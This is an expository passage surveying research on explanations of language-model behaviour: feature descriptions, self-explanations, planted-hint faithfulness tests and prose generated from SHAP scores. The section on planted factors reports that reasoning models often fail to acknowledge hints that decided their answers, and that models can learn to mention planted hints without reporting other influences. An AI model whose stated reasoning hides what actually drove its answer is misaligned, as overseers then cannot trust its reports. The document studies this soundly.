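Even an accurate description of when a feature is active leaves out what the network does with that feature. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions help a reader predict a language model's behaviour. They first collected unexpected behaviours from real conversations and edited the prompts to find what caused each behaviour.

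In one case, the researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a short function, randomNum(max, min), which adds a random whole number to its second parameter. The call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names caused most of these errors, since Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses when the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

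An AI reader, Claude Opus 4.8, then saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Half of the test consisted of edits that made little difference but were meant to look plausible, since an investigator had thought them worth trying. Some readers could look up descriptions of the most active learned features at chosen tokens. Others could use one of two tools that describe a network's internal values in ordinary language.

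None of the three tools improved the predictions, even with readers from OpenAI and Google, or after another model had searched overnight for better instructions for using the tools. The descriptions usually mentioned both the thing the edit changed and the behaviour itself, but not the connection between them, so the readers had many of the variables in the two-part criterion but almost none of the steps. For one tool, the researchers found explicit statements that one thing caused another for only 0.6% of the edits that had changed the behaviour.

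Similar tools have helped investigators find behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into models. Those behaviours are easier to spot because they tend to leave concepts in the network's activity that appear nowhere in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also didn't let their readers change the network's internal values, since that would be close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Some of the effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows how much a perfect description would have helped.

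### A language model's own account

Language models can also explain their own answers, either by reasoning step by step beforehand or by justifying them afterwards. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that these explanations improved AI readers' predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and that for the best models they corrected about a third of the readers' wrong predictions.

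People seem to benefit less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and predicted its answer to a related question each time. With GPT-4's explanation of the first answer, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

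The gain also depended on how the researchers produced the second question. It was 6 points when they added background facts to the original question and −2 points when they had GPT-3.5 write a variation. On average, the explanations helped a strong AI reader by about 15 points and a weaker one by about 30. But on the questions that people also answered, the AI reader's prediction matched theirs only about 60% of the time, not far above chance for yes-or-no answers. Results with AI readers are therefore weak evidence about what people will learn from an explanation.

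An explanation can also raise the score by teaching the reader about the task instead of the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) studied three small open models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Step-by-step reasoning about one question improved an AI reader's predictions for another question on the same passage by 18 to 24 points, while justifications written after the answer added only 3 to 4 points. The researchers then gave the reader one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from information that helped predict any of the models, such as the fact that the passage doesn't mention what the question asks about.

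A model may be no better at predicting its own behaviour than another model trained to predict it. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's, using the same kind of data. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Open-ended explanations by a model trained to describe its own behaviour helped weak AI readers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and these were often wrong.

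### Planting a factor and looking for it in the account

For most answers, nobody knows what a complete account would have to mention. The planted-factor test gets around this by adding a factor that the researchers control:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changes to the one in the hint.
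4. Count how many of the accounts in those cases acknowledge the hint.

If a hint changes the model's answers to 40 questions and the model acknowledges the hint in 10 of them, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. Researchers need to ask each question with the hint more than once, because a model's answer can change by chance even when the prompt stays the same, so a single changed answer may not be due to the hint.

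Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to two models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In most cases, a reader who relied on the written reasoning would have missed the hint that decided the answer.

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues reported results for a related task, in which a model explains its answer after giving it. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, correctly judged whether a hint was responsible for its answer 59% of the time before training on explanations of its own behaviour and 68% afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the conversation, was right 64% of the time. A much smaller Qwen model didn't improve with training. These figures measure correct attribution, so they can't show whether models acknowledge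 hints more often now than in 2025.

A good result with planted hints may not carry over to ordinary questions. Karvonen and colleagues note that the method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* produced a 35-point improvement with hints but only a 2-point improvement on general benchmark questions. A model can learn to mention planted hints, such as a professor's opinion, without learning to report other influences on its answers.

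### Text written from importance scores

Many people find SHAP scores hard to read, so developers use language models to turn them into prose. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write short narratives from SHAP scores and then grade them. A narrative gets full marks for "completeness" if it mentions every feature in its source list, each feature's value, and whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction. Three simple prompts with no sample narratives each averaged 4 out of 4.

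The grader compares the text only with the scores, not with the model, so it can't detect what the scores leave out or whether the list is short. One sample list for a house-price model has just two entries, living area and the size of the second floor. A narrative that mentions both would count as "complete", although the data contain 79 features.

Ben's SHAP scores could be put into words like this: "Your monthly repayment of 1,100 counted most against you. Your income of 3,200 also counted slightly against you, while your clean payment record counted in your favour." This text would get full marks for accuracy and completeness, but Ben could learn no more from it than from the scores about how large a loan he could get.

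Better writing doesn't make up for the missing information. In their study of Wikipedia questions, Hong and Roth also converted importance scores into text. A fixed template that quoted the highest-scoring sentence of the passage improved the AI reader's predictions by 10 to 17 points, while one that named the highest-scoring word had almost no effect. When a language model rewrote the highest-scoring evidence as fluent prose, the predictions improved by only about 2 points.

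Fluent text can also suggest steps that the scores don't contain. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue that explanations should be stories with a beginning, a middle and an end. They show that standard measures of text quality can rate empty, circular text as highly as a real explanation, and they propose seven measures of how story-like an explanation is. One of them shuffles the sentences and checks how much harder the text becomes for a language model to predict:

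continuous structure rate = (perplexity after shuffling − original perplexity) / original perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly the language model predicts the text. The rate is high when sentence order matters.

In their example, a credit model classifies a 22-year-old applicant as a good risk. The story begins with the size of the loan, which counts against her. Her age then pulls the assessment back, and her status as a renter builds "on that shift". This is easier to follow than a list of five scores, but the scores don't show that the model used the loan size first or that one factor built on another. SHAP averages over every order in which the features could be added, so the order in the story is invented.
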